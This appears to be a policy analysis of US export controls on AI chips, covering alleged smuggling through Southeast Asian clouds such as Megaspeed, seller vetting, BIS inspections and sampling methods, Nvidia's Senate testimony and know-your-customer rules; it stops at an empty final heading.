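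Opponents argue that renting defeats the purpose of the controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said American chips in data centers outside China were fueling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. BIS described the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told Huang and Lin that remote access had consistently worried the department.

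The effect of cutting off a customer's access depends on whether it uses the chips to train models or to run them. Once its engineers have taken a trained model home, closing the account does not take it back. Running a model for millions of users requires computing power every day, so a cutoff would hurt immediately unless the company could move the work to chips inside China. The US therefore has leverage over the next model and over services that run abroad, but almost none over a model that is already finished.

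BIS says it wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. By that standard, the critics have the better argument, because 2,300 Blackwell chips can train the same model in Jakarta as in Shanghai. Renting looks better if the companies would otherwise smuggle chips rather than go without. People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had become harder by mid-2025, which was pushing Chinese companies to take their data abroad. If customers switch that readily, tighter limits on renting could push some of them back to smuggling.

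## How smaller clouds differ from the largest ones

The alleged smuggling cases involve companies such as Megaspeed, OBON and Aperia, not Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But CoreWeave, an American AI cloud listed on Nasdaq, shares many of the features that make Megaspeed look suspicious, so these cases don't show that small clouds in general are the problem.

### Microsoft, CoreWeave and Megaspeed

CoreWeave started in a garage in New Jersey, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It was founded in 2017 and launched its cloud in 2020. Its founders include three former commodity traders (Fortune, 2025), so an unusual background for a cloud company is little evidence of smuggling. Its revenue rose more than eightfold in 2024 and then more than doubled in 2025.

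| | Microsoft | CoreWeave | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1975 | 2017 | 2015, in AI since 2023 |
| Revenue in 2024 | $245 billion (year to June) | $1.9 billion | $294 million |
| Published accounts | Detailed, audited, quarterly | Detailed, audited, quarterly | Annual filing in Singapore |
| Control | Many shareholders | Founders, through shares with extra votes | A holding company, Swiftdata |
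| Main source of money | Its own profits | Loans, share sales and customer contracts | Apparently supplier credit and customer deposits |
| Customers | Millions, across many products | Microsoft, 67% of 2025 revenue | Apparently Alibaba above all |
| Data centers | Owns many, leases others | Leases them, starting to build its own | Leases them |

Megaspeed's finances are less unusual than they first appear. In October 2025, The New York Times wrote that the source of the company's billions was unclear. The Alibaba deposits that Reuters later found probably explain much of the money, and CoreWeave also uses signed contracts to finance its hardware. Unlike Megaspeed, CoreWeave borrows heavily from lenders who can seize collateral if it defaults. A lender with a claim on servers has its own reason to find out where they are. In Shanghai, a bank's paperwork revealed a GB300 rack.

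Megaspeed and CoreWeave differ less in their published accounts than one might expect. Outsiders know Megaspeed's revenue and assets only because of its filings. In its report, CoreWeave also names its dominant customer, lists the countries where it rents data centers and describes the risks it faces. It discloses "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting as well. A stock market listing therefore doesn't guarantee good records, though it does force a company to tell investors about problems with them.

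Megaspeed also has a lot of paperwork, including the 110 contract approvals that Reuters reviewed, but it has not published a list showing which building each chip is in. Its lawyers plan a census, which may mean that no reliable list exists, or only that nobody outside the company would trust its list.

Control is concentrated at both companies. Fortune reported that three founders held 83% of the votes when CoreWeave was preparing to sell shares in 2025. Anyone can look up their names, and investors can sue them. Swiftdata belongs on paper to Megaspeed's director, who is from Singapore but based in Shanghai. New York Times reporters went to Swiftdata's address and found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him.

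The same reporters found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday. The address on its Malaysian unit's shipping records was a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. A cloud provider that leases whole racks to one tenant may not need many staff, especially if a landlord runs the building. Still, these findings distinguish Megaspeed from CoreWeave more clearly than its age, growth or reliance on one customer does.

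Aperia's executives were known by name, so it doesn't resemble an anonymous shell company either. Knowing who runs a company makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't show where the servers went.

### What makes diversion easier, and what only hides it

Some features of a small cloud would help a smuggler move chips, while others would only keep outsiders from noticing the move.

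Rented space helps smugglers because tenants move equipment all the time, so servers can leave without attracting attention. A company that rents from several landlords can also keep any one of them from seeing all its equipment. Renting is not a sign of guilt, though. CoreWeave also leases data centers, and says "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". Renting can also help expose smuggling, because the landlord holds access records and power readings that the tenant can't easily alter, whereas a smuggler who owned the building could alter both.

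Buying through intermediaries also helps smugglers, because each extra company in the chain might accept a false answer. A buyer turned away by one seller can also try again under another name. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Shao's companies did this for Megaspeed. Malaysian import records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology in a year, mostly from the server maker Aivres, according to The New York Times. Nvidia was at least one step removed from those sales.

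A single dominant customer makes diversion easier because nobody else would notice missing machines. If a cloud with 10,000 customers shipped a third of its servers to China, many customers would complain that their programs had stopped. A customer that rents every server can simply agree with the cloud on where to put them. The risk depends on who the customer is. Microsoft can buy Nvidia chips legally and has no reason to want CoreWeave's servers smuggled, but a Chinese company that can't buy the chips at home might have one.

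Private accounts and layers of holding companies can hide who is behind a smaller cloud, but they don't help anyone get a rack through customs. Revealing who really owned Swiftdata, for example, wouldn't bring back any chips already in China. Requiring companies to name their owners would therefore leave the physical route open, though it would raise the risk for the people using it.

When hidden ownership conceals that the real buyer has its headquarters in China, the unlicensed purchase is itself a violation. A reliable ownership register would be more useful in these cases than warehouse inspections.

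### Is small size the problem?

Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, although Nvidia described it to The New York Times in October 2025 as "running a small commercial cloud". Megaspeed imported 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. That is more than half of the 250,000 that CoreWeave, one of the world's best-known AI clouds, reported across 32 data centers in its March 2025 filing.

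Small orders are also a less efficient way to smuggle. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that shell companies could get about 1,500 Nvidia chips into China in 2025, and that real cloud providers could get about 14,000. Both estimates have very wide ranges, and the totals now look too low, but a buyer still has to be fairly large to divert tens of thousands of chips.

The largest clouds also accept Chinese customers. Reuters reported in August 2024, based on public tender documents, that Chinese state-linked institutions had sought access to restricted chips on Amazon's cloud through Chinese intermediaries. Amazon said it complied with US law, which generally allowed remote access. The chips stayed in Amazon's data centers.

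Google has an additional protection that no small cloud can copy. It designs some of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Grunewald and Aird rated their smuggling risk as low because Google used them only in its own data centers and didn't sell them. Smugglers therefore couldn't order TPUs by posing as legitimate buyers.

Most smaller clouds have not been accused of smuggling. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips. Only a handful of cloud companies have appeared in public smuggling investigations. Some clouds that divert chips have surely escaped notice, but the known cases give no reason to suspect the typical small cloud.

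Larger cloud companies have more to lose if their suppliers cut them off. CoreWeave ended 2025 with $66.8 billion in signed contracts it had yet to fulfill, including contracts with OpenAI and Meta, and it needs a steady supply of new chips to fulfill them. A company set up only to divert chips has no such business to lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a diversion would earn $100 million and that getting caught would cost CoreWeave $5 billion in future profits. The diversion would make financial sense only if the chance of getting caught were below 2%, since 2% of $5 billion is $100 million. A front company with only $2 million of furniture and deposits to lose would profit even if it were certain to be caught later. The threat of prison might be the only thing that deters the people behind it, and they may live in a country that won't extradite them.

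Megaspeed falls between these extremes. It had a lot to lose, with $3 billion of assets and a valuable customer, and it has already lost some of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's landlord, Bridge Data Centres, gave 68.4 megawatts of Megaspeed's power capacity to another cloud company, Zenplayer. That is enough for about 38,000 Blackwell chips at 130 kilowatts per rack. A company that loses a building can still have its chips, and if it can no longer run them in Malaysia, it has a stronger motive to sell them to somebody who can.

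The argument about losses is also incomplete, because an employee who expects a private reward may accept a risk that would make no sense for the employer. Super Micro had far more to lose than any front company, yet prosecutors allege that one of its co-founders helped divert its servers. The same could happen inside a very large cloud, although moving thousands of servers out of its own guarded buildings would require many colleagues to ignore what was happening.

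### Why most alarms would be false

A seller who can't judge a cloud by its size might instead use a checklist, flagging clouds that are young, fast-growing, opaque and dependent on one customer. The checklist would catch some smugglers, but it would also flag many honest companies, more than most people expect.

Take an invented example. There are 200 smaller clouds, and 5 of them divert chips. A screen flags 80% of the diverters and 10% of the honest companies:

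- Diverters flagged: 5 × 80% = 4
- Honest companies flagged: 195 × 10% = 19.5, or about 20
- Share of flags that are right: 4 ÷ 23.5 = 17%

Only about one in six flagged companies is a diverter, even though the screen clears 90% of honest companies. Honest companies are so much more common that the 10% wrongly flagged far outnumber the diverters caught. The screen catches nearly all the diverters, but the one it misses now looks clean.

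Catching every diverter would barely improve the screen, because it would flag all 5 diverters but still flag the same 20 honest companies, so one flag in five would be correct. Halving the false alarms instead, from 10% of honest companies to 5%, would help more, raising the share of correct flags to 29%. That share also depends heavily on how common diversion is. If only 1 of the 200 clouds were diverting chips, about one flag in 26 would be correct, compared with almost half if 20 were.

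Nobody knows the real figures, and a crude checklist could easily do worse than 10%. SemiAnalysis tracked 124 providers in October 2024 and 209 about a year later, so at least 85 were new to its list, although some may have existed earlier. A rule that flagged every newcomer would therefore flag at least 40% of the providers it tracked. In its early years, CoreWeave would have failed a checklist based on youth, rapid growth, rented buildings and a few dominant customers.

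People also disagree about what counts as a red flag. Nvidia officials told The New York Times that Megaspeed had raised none. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, saw "many red flags", including Megaspeed's claims about its ownership and its possible ties to companies under sanctions. He spoke after the investigation became known, when warning signs are easier to recognize.

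The most useful flags probably concern a particular order rather than the type of company placing it. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit imported $25.4 million worth of servers with H800s, the slower chips that also looked out of place among Aperia's purchases. Megaspeed could have had an innocent reason, such as a discount on stock that Nvidia's partners could no longer sell in China. But few honest cloud providers outside China would place such an order, so asking about it would cause few false alarms.

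If five flags in six are wrong, a seller should investigate flagged companies before deciding whether to refuse them. In the example, refusing every flagged company would stop 4 diverters but deny chips to 20 honest businesses, some of which would probably fail. Investigating only the flagged companies would take about 24 investigations rather than 200. If those investigations exposed three-quarters of the flagged diverters and wrongly implicated one in 20 of the honest companies, the seller would refuse 3 diverters and 1 honest company.

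This works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first, such as a call to the landlord, rather than just rereading the buyer's documents.

The seller would also need to delay delivery until the check is finished. Company-1 allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks, so an investigation that began after delivery would have come too late. A short delay costs an honest cloud some rental income, but it keeps the chips in the seller's warehouse, where a smuggler can't use them.

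Size helps inspectors decide which flagged company to check first. If there is a one-in-six chance that a company is diverting 50,000 chips, the expected number diverted is about 8,000. For a company with 60 chips, the same chance gives an expected number of 10. Inspectors with limited time should visit the bigger buyer first, even though its size makes it no more likely to be diverting chips.

### The complaint that screening favors American giants

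Most of the cost of compliance checks is the same for every company, so it takes up a larger share of a small cloud's revenue. A compliance team with an annual budget of $2 million would use a fifth of the revenue of a cloud earning $10 million a year, but a negligible share of Microsoft's. Delays also hurt small companies more. If a small cloud waits six months for a license while a larger rival installs the same chips immediately, its customers may sign with the rival before its servers arrive.

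The November 2026 rule adds a difference based on nationality. It newly requires a license for sales to Thailand and four other countries, but exempts sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters. For exempt sales, the seller only has to file a report, according to Morrison Foerster. If a Thai cloud company and a qualifying American one ordered identical servers for use in Bangkok, only the Thai company would have to wait for a license.

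The five governments have more at stake than a few start-ups. A country that wants its own AI industry may not want foreign companies that answer to the US government to own all its computing power. Thailand Business News warned in *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) that limits on serving Chinese companies could also affect Thailand's planned data centers, worth 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion).

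Refusing to sell chips to smaller clouds could also hurt American customers. In 2025 Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds, paid the much younger CoreWeave about $3.4 billion for computing capacity, roughly two-thirds of CoreWeave's $5.1 billion revenue. If sellers had refused to supply CoreWeave when it was small and unknown, Microsoft would have had one fewer place to rent capacity.

The US government can reply that it treats companies differently because of what it can enforce. An American company has executives, bank accounts and buildings within reach of US courts. If a company in Jakarta or Bangkok breaks the rules, Washington can blacklist it and ask the local government for help, but such help has come slowly in the Megaspeed investigations. BIS says it still wants the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes".

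This is a reasonable argument for treating foreign buyers differently, but where a company is headquartered is only a rough guide to its risk. The exemption can cover a tiny cloud in Texas but not a large, long-established telecom company in Singapore. The company that allegedly sent 400 chips from Tampa to China was American, and so is Super Micro. Having a headquarters in the US makes it easier to punish smugglers afterward but does little to prevent the smuggling.

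The complaint is strongest against long license delays and automatic refusals, which punish honest companies for resembling dishonest ones, and much weaker against inspections. It is fair to ask a small cloud that wants to compete with Microsoft to show that its servers exist and are switched on, provided the inspector comes quickly and the company can get its chips once it passes. Governments in the region could make inspections cheaper by accepting joint ones or paying for them, since their honest clouds would benefit most from a credible way to prove their honesty.

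## Partner vetting and on-site inspection by chip sellers and officials

Nvidia and the server makers can stop a diversion more easily than anyone else because they can refuse to ship. After the chips have shipped, checking for diversion requires someone to travel to the data center, get inside and compare the chips there with a reliable list. Both Nvidia and the US government sent people to Megaspeed, and it is still unclear how many chips the company has.

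### What sellers check before they ship

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) describes a global team at Nvidia that evaluates potential sales, researches buyers and looks for red flags. He gives no figures for the team's size or the number of buyers it turns away. Much of the information such a team reviews comes from the buyers themselves.

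Nvidia also runs a partner program for cloud companies. Because Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, approving a cloud partner is one of the few times it directly assesses the company that will run the chips. The approval presumably also reassures server makers and lenders that have done less research of their own.

In November 2023, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to a new Singapore entity, and Nvidia certified it only four days later, according to The New York Times, as cited in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). This account fits the company register better than reports that count the four days from Megaspeed's creation, because the company had existed since 2015. The Commerce Department had tightened its rule on Chinese-owned buyers three weeks before the transfer. Megaspeed had no customers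 and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

Nvidia may have started its review months earlier, so the vetting may have taken longer than four days. But in that case, most of the review covered the company under its previous owner. The ownership change came so soon after a rule about ownership that Nvidia had good reason to start the review again.

Server makers run their own checks, and one company's refusal does not bind the others. Super Micro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, four months before Nvidia did. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia's ban, possibly including Aivres. Nvidia's partners can supply Aivres without a license because US controls do not cover sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. BIS can make a refusal apply much more widely by putting the buyer on the Entity List,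 but it did not list Megaspeed until 17 months after Nvidia's ban.

### The warning signs BIS published

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists 11 red flags for exporters to look for and steps to take before selling to a new customer.

Some of the red flags would apply to almost every customer. One is having received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another is having received some before then but far more since. Any cloud provider that has grown with the AI boom meets one or the other.

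Other flags are rarer and therefore more useful:

- The buyer has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- The buyer gives a home address for a quantity of chips that no individual would use.
- The end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The company receiving the goods is in a business that has no need for many AI chips.
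- The buyer won't disclose where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The buyer shares an address with a company on a US blacklist.

The Tampa real-estate company would have raised the red flag about a buyer's line of business, and the addresses of Megaspeed's owner and its Malaysian unit should also have raised questions. BIS published its list of red flags after Megaspeed had already made many of its purchases, but a seller could have looked up the addresses without that guidance.

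The tenth flag is a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips. BIS recommends asking the data center for a written statement that it has the infrastructure and that the end user may operate there. As a best practice, the seller should then visit the site or send an independent auditor. BIS says data centers of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny because they could give Chinese companies enough chips to train AI models. At 130 kilowatts per rack, 10 megawatts would power about 77 racks, or 5,500 Blackwell chips.

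A seller can estimate from the order form how much power the chips will need. The 17,544 GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 fill about 244 racks and need roughly 32 megawatts. If the buyer has leased only 5 megawatts of data center capacity, most of the chips will have to go somewhere else.

However, a seller sees only its own orders. Megaspeed had at least 86 megawatts of capacity at two landlords, so a 32-megawatt order would have looked reasonable. But the 68,000 or more Blackwell chips it had imported by then needed about 123 megawatts, not counting older models. Only Nvidia and the US government are well placed to add up the orders from every supplier, which is necessary to catch such a mismatch. The written statement also has to come from the real landlord, since prosecutors allege that Company-1's leases were false.

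The last flag applies when a cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Megaspeed could not truthfully have confirmed this, because its main customer was Alibaba. But renting to Alibaba was generally lawful, so this flag alone did not mean that a sale was illegal.

Sellers do not have to follow the list step by step, but they break the law if they go ahead with a sale knowing that a violation is about to occur. BIS also warns that they may not "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement, so a salesperson who notices three of the flags and asks no questions is taking a legal risk.

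### When the buyer won't open the boxes

Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia began to suspect Megaspeed during a site visit. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list.

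The refusal might have been innocent, since an operator may not want visitors unpacking million-dollar racks before the installation crew arrives, particularly if that could lead to a dispute over damage. But Megaspeed could have offered another date or opened a few boxes that Nvidia chose. Unopened boxes are also what an inspector most needs to check, given the replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Company-1 case.

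A chip designer can enter a customer's building only if a contract allows it or the customer agrees, and its main threat is to stop selling. That threat didn't stop Megaspeed from importing $787 million of GB300s five months after the ban.

Warranty and support records can help sellers check who has their servers without traveling. A repair request normally identifies the machine and the requester. If a server sold to a company in Bangkok is sent in for repair by a customer the seller doesn't recognize, the seller has a lead. However, anyone holding a diverted server has good reason not to ask Nvidia for help.

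A lack of repair requests could reveal more about a large fleet than about a single server. Suppose that 2% of chips need a repair each year, which is an invented figure. A cloud running 50,000 chips should then make about 1,000 requests a year. If it made none, the chips would probably not be running where the seller thought they were. They could still be in a warehouse, so the lack of requests would only be a reason to visit. Nvidia says Commerce allows it to send Megaspeed replacement parts, so it should have records of such requests.

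### How US officials inspect

BIS calls its own inspections end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) explains how they work. A BIS specialist picks a shipment or buyer that looks risky. An export control officer, a special agent or a visiting team then arranges the trip through the US embassy and the host government, goes to the site and collects evidence. BIS does a pre-license check before it decides on a license, and a post-shipment verification after the goods have left.

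The inspector recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the goods as promised, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the inspector could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or could not be found.

BIS has no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so it needs the cooperation of the host government and the buyer for on-site checks, which gives both of them advance notice. If a buyer refuses a check, BIS can put it on a watch list, which means closer scrutiny of later license applications, or on the public Unverified List, which adds restrictions. Kurland, a BIS enforcement official, told Congress that BIS had put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule checks in time (Kurland 2024). The threat of being listed works best on a company that wants to keep buying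 American goods under its own name.

The host government may want to help but lack the information. Malaysia's minister Johari Abdul Ghani said authorities were struggling to enforce new rules because they had no proper records of the country's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). A full count would be hard for either government alone, because Washington can get the sellers' records while Malaysian officers can enter the buildings.

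### Too few inspectors, and how they choose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, and only 54 took place before shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them, or roughly 1,620. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers that June, which works out to about 135 checks each for the year, or more than two a week.

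The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a regional export control office for Southeast Asia in the US embassy in Singapore. That office can't have many officers. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas in total.

Peters (2026), who runs the enforcement unit, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that it had $87 million in fiscal 2025. Peters called the unit's resources "spread thin". In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it had 299 positions and $122 million, less than a sixth of the value of Megaspeed's November 2025 delivery. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

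More money alone would not produce a sensible staffing plan. BIS last did a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It has since worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found bigger problems with how BIS used the inspectors it had. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand. One looked back 12 months and another five years, and most did not say whether they used the official targeting guidelines. The audit covered goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Of 676 checks on these goods, 38 were unfavorable, meaning inspectors found signs of a violation, and 94 were unverified, meaning they could not finish the check. BIS left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off its watch list and took almost two years to add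 another.

The auditors also calculated that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items a year. This low rate matters less for AI chips than for the small electronic parts that Russia buys, because a few companies import most of the AI chips in Southeast Asia and put them in large buildings. An officer who visited the 20 biggest buyers twice a year would make 40 checks, about 2% of the fiscal 2025 total. The value of those visits would depend on how the officer chose which chips to examine.

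The November 2026 license requirement should help BIS check buyers earlier. When Malaysian cloud providers could buy without a license, BIS had no application to hold up and often learned about a sale afterwards. Now it can do a pre-license check while the servers are still in the seller's warehouse. It could also make future access for inspectors a condition of the license, so that a buyer who refused to open a box would be in breach.

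### How many chips an inspector needs to check

An inspector can check a small random sample, rather than count 136,000 chips, to find out whether a large share is missing. If a share *f* of the fleet is missing, the chance that all *n* chips in a sample are present is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the same formula as for replica servers.

Nvidia's count fell 50,000 short of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips, or 37%. Suppose that all of those chips really were gone, and an inspector drew ten serial numbers at random from the import records. The chance of finding all ten would be:

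0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1%

So ten chips, which one person could check in a day if they were in the same building, would have exposed a shortfall of that size 99 times out of 100. Smaller shortfalls take more work:

| Share of chips missing | Chance that ten chips are all present | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1% | 7 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
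| 0.5% | 95% | 598 |

The last column comes from setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *n*. For a 2% shortfall, *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3, which rounds up to 149. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 149 checks work about as well for 136,000 chips as for 13,600. But 2% of 136,000 is 2,720 chips, worth about $122 million at the price Megaspeed paid for its GB300s, and a sample of 149 would miss a shortfall of that size about one time in 20.

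These figures hold only if the inspector draws the sample from the right list. If the operator supplies the list, it will contain only the chips that the operator can produce. Nvidia's list of 86,000 chips would have been no better, because the other 50,000 may not have been on it. The list has to come from the sellers' invoices, reconciled with customs entries, though those entries may give only a quantity. McGuire wants investigators to get this information from Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers.

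Inspectors must also verify each chip's identity electronically, using a secret key stored inside it, because anyone can move a sticker to another chip. This check also makes advance notice less damaging. An operator with two weeks' warning could tidy a warehouse, but to pass the inspection it would have to bring the actual chip back from, say, Shanghai.

Blackwell racks usually move whole, so testing all 72 chips in one rack gives little more information than testing one. The inspector should follow the random list from rack to rack and site to site, even though walking down a single row would be much quicker. If the operator says a chip is in a locked warehouse or at a site with no power, the inspector has to mark it as missing until someone can switch it on.

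A missing chip may be away for repair, so its absence alone does not prove smuggling. If an honest cloud provider has 2% of its chips away for repair, an inspector who checks 149 will probably find at least one missing. The operator should then be able to produce a repair record, which the server maker can confirm. If 37 chips in a sample of 100 are missing and have no repair records, maintenance is unlikely to be the reason. That sample would also suggest that roughly 28% to 46% of the fleet is missing.

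### From "no evidence" to the Senate hearing

In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. That same month, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia banned the company. In November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that Megaspeed's inventory was all in place, but did not disclose that Megaspeed had not let Nvidia's inspectors open some boxes.

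On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgment of something he had long denied.

Jensen Huang conceded less than the headlines suggested. He did not accept that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and he said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send them to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The *Liaw* indictment gives reason to doubt that claim, although Liaw denies the charges.

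Reports of when he learned about the suspicions are also hard to reconcile. NPR reports that he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Straits Times reports that he first became aware in 2025 that it might be. The reporters may have condensed two different answers. But if he knew of the investigation in 2024, then he already knew about the US government's suspicions when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence.

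The earlier statement could still have been literally true, because a pending investigation and a closed box are grounds for suspicion but don't show where a chip went. Still, a company's lack of evidence isn't very reassuring when it hasn't seen inside the boxes. Huang's testimony also gives a third possible reason for the June ban, besides the Commerce request and the bad publicity that Teter mentioned to a White House official. All three may have contributed.

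McGuire writes that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and got evasive answers.

### Whether sellers have enough reason to look

Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Johor or ends up in Shanghai. If the company turns a buyer away, it loses the sale immediately, and a competitor or one of its own partners may take the order. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the harshest version of this argument, Senator Elizabeth Warren's accusation that Huang had spent years increasing his company's profits "by putting America's national security at risk".

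The law offsets this incentive less than one might expect. The maximum fine under the main export control statute is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and Peters told Congress that this was too low to deter. If a seller makes $5 million of profit on a $10 million sale, the largest possible fine is $20 million, so on money alone the sale pays off unless the chance of a full fine is above 25%. A server maker that makes only $1 million of profit on the same sale would be deterred by any chance above 5%. Prison terms and lost contracts add to the deterrent, but prosecutors first have to show what somebody knew.

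Sellers can also have a legal reason not to check. A seller deceived by a forged lease has a good defense, but a seller who called the landlord, heard something odd and shipped anyway has a much worse one. The rule against self-blinding is meant to stop companies from deliberately avoiding such information, but it is hard to prove that a seller skipped a phone call for that reason. McGuire concludes that the affair shows the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies", and that there was, at a minimum, a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia.

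Nvidia rejects this. Huang told the committee he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He argued that smuggling was too complex for any company to stop alone. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. It has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, though Huang conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. After the hearing, Nvidia said his testimony had made clear that it complied with export control laws (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

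A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This counts in Nvidia's favor, but how much depends on how hard the department has looked. CBS News reported that when Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall." Also, the department looks for crimes, and a company can vet its buyers poorly without committing one. Huang's assurance is about what Nvidia believed and doesn't show how much it tried to find out.

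Sellers' checks have worked better than Nvidia's critics sometimes suggest. Compliance staff stopped the 750-server order through Thailand. At Super Micro, they blocked Megaspeed and twice paused shipments to Company-1, although Super Micro then resumed them. Compliance staff need the authority to keep a hold in place even when a senior vice president wants it lifted for a nine-figure order.

The November 2026 license requirement may help them more than the new job titles. When a sale to Malaysia or Singapore needs a license, BIS can refuse it if the seller cannot show where the chips will run, so a seller that does not know can now lose the order.

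## Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Cloud companies deal directly with the people who use their chips, but Nvidia and the server makers usually don't. Since 2024, the US government has tried several ways to make cloud companies identify these users. The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires an export license for chips going to a data center that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, so the seller and the cloud company both need to know who the data center's customers are.

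### Three earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses and payment details, identify beneficial owners, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal came from worries about hackers renting American servers under false names. The rule would have covered American providers and the foreign firms that resell their services, but not a Singapore cloud with its own chips, such as Megaspeed. The department had not finalized it when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the executive order on which the AI training reports were based.

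The second attempt gave cloud providers that wanted chips quickly a reason to open their records to the US government. Starting in the fall of 2024, a data center abroad could apply to become a "validated end user". If it passed a government review of its security and customers, it could buy restricted chips without a separate license for each order.

This scheme lasted less than four months in its original form. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split it into "Universal" and "National" authorizations, according to *Taking Stock* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Universal authorizations were for companies from the US and close allies that wanted to build in many countries, and National authorizations were for other companies building in one country. Both had strict security standards and quotas, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

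The AI Diffusion Rule was far more ambitious. Its stated goal, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), was to keep advanced AI models from malicious actors while giving responsible foreign companies access to them and to large clusters of chips. Most countries would have been allocated 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS would have presumed approval up to that limit and denial beyond it. Megaspeed had at least 68,000 Blackwell chips by November 2025. Those chips alone are equivalent to about 170,000 H100s, more than three times one country's allocation.

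The allocation did not depend on a country's size. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gave India and the Solomon Islands as examples and predicted "a compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS".

The rule also addressed remote access, but only by requiring some buyers to make a promise. For certain sales under an exception for 18 allied countries and territories, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside that group, including by providing cloud access, according to a summary on JD Supra. For shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

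The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but its text, which had rewritten some older requirements, remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible gap that might have let Chinese-owned companies abroad buy Blackwell chips without a license, but says Trump officials dispute whether the gap ever existed.

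### What needs a license now

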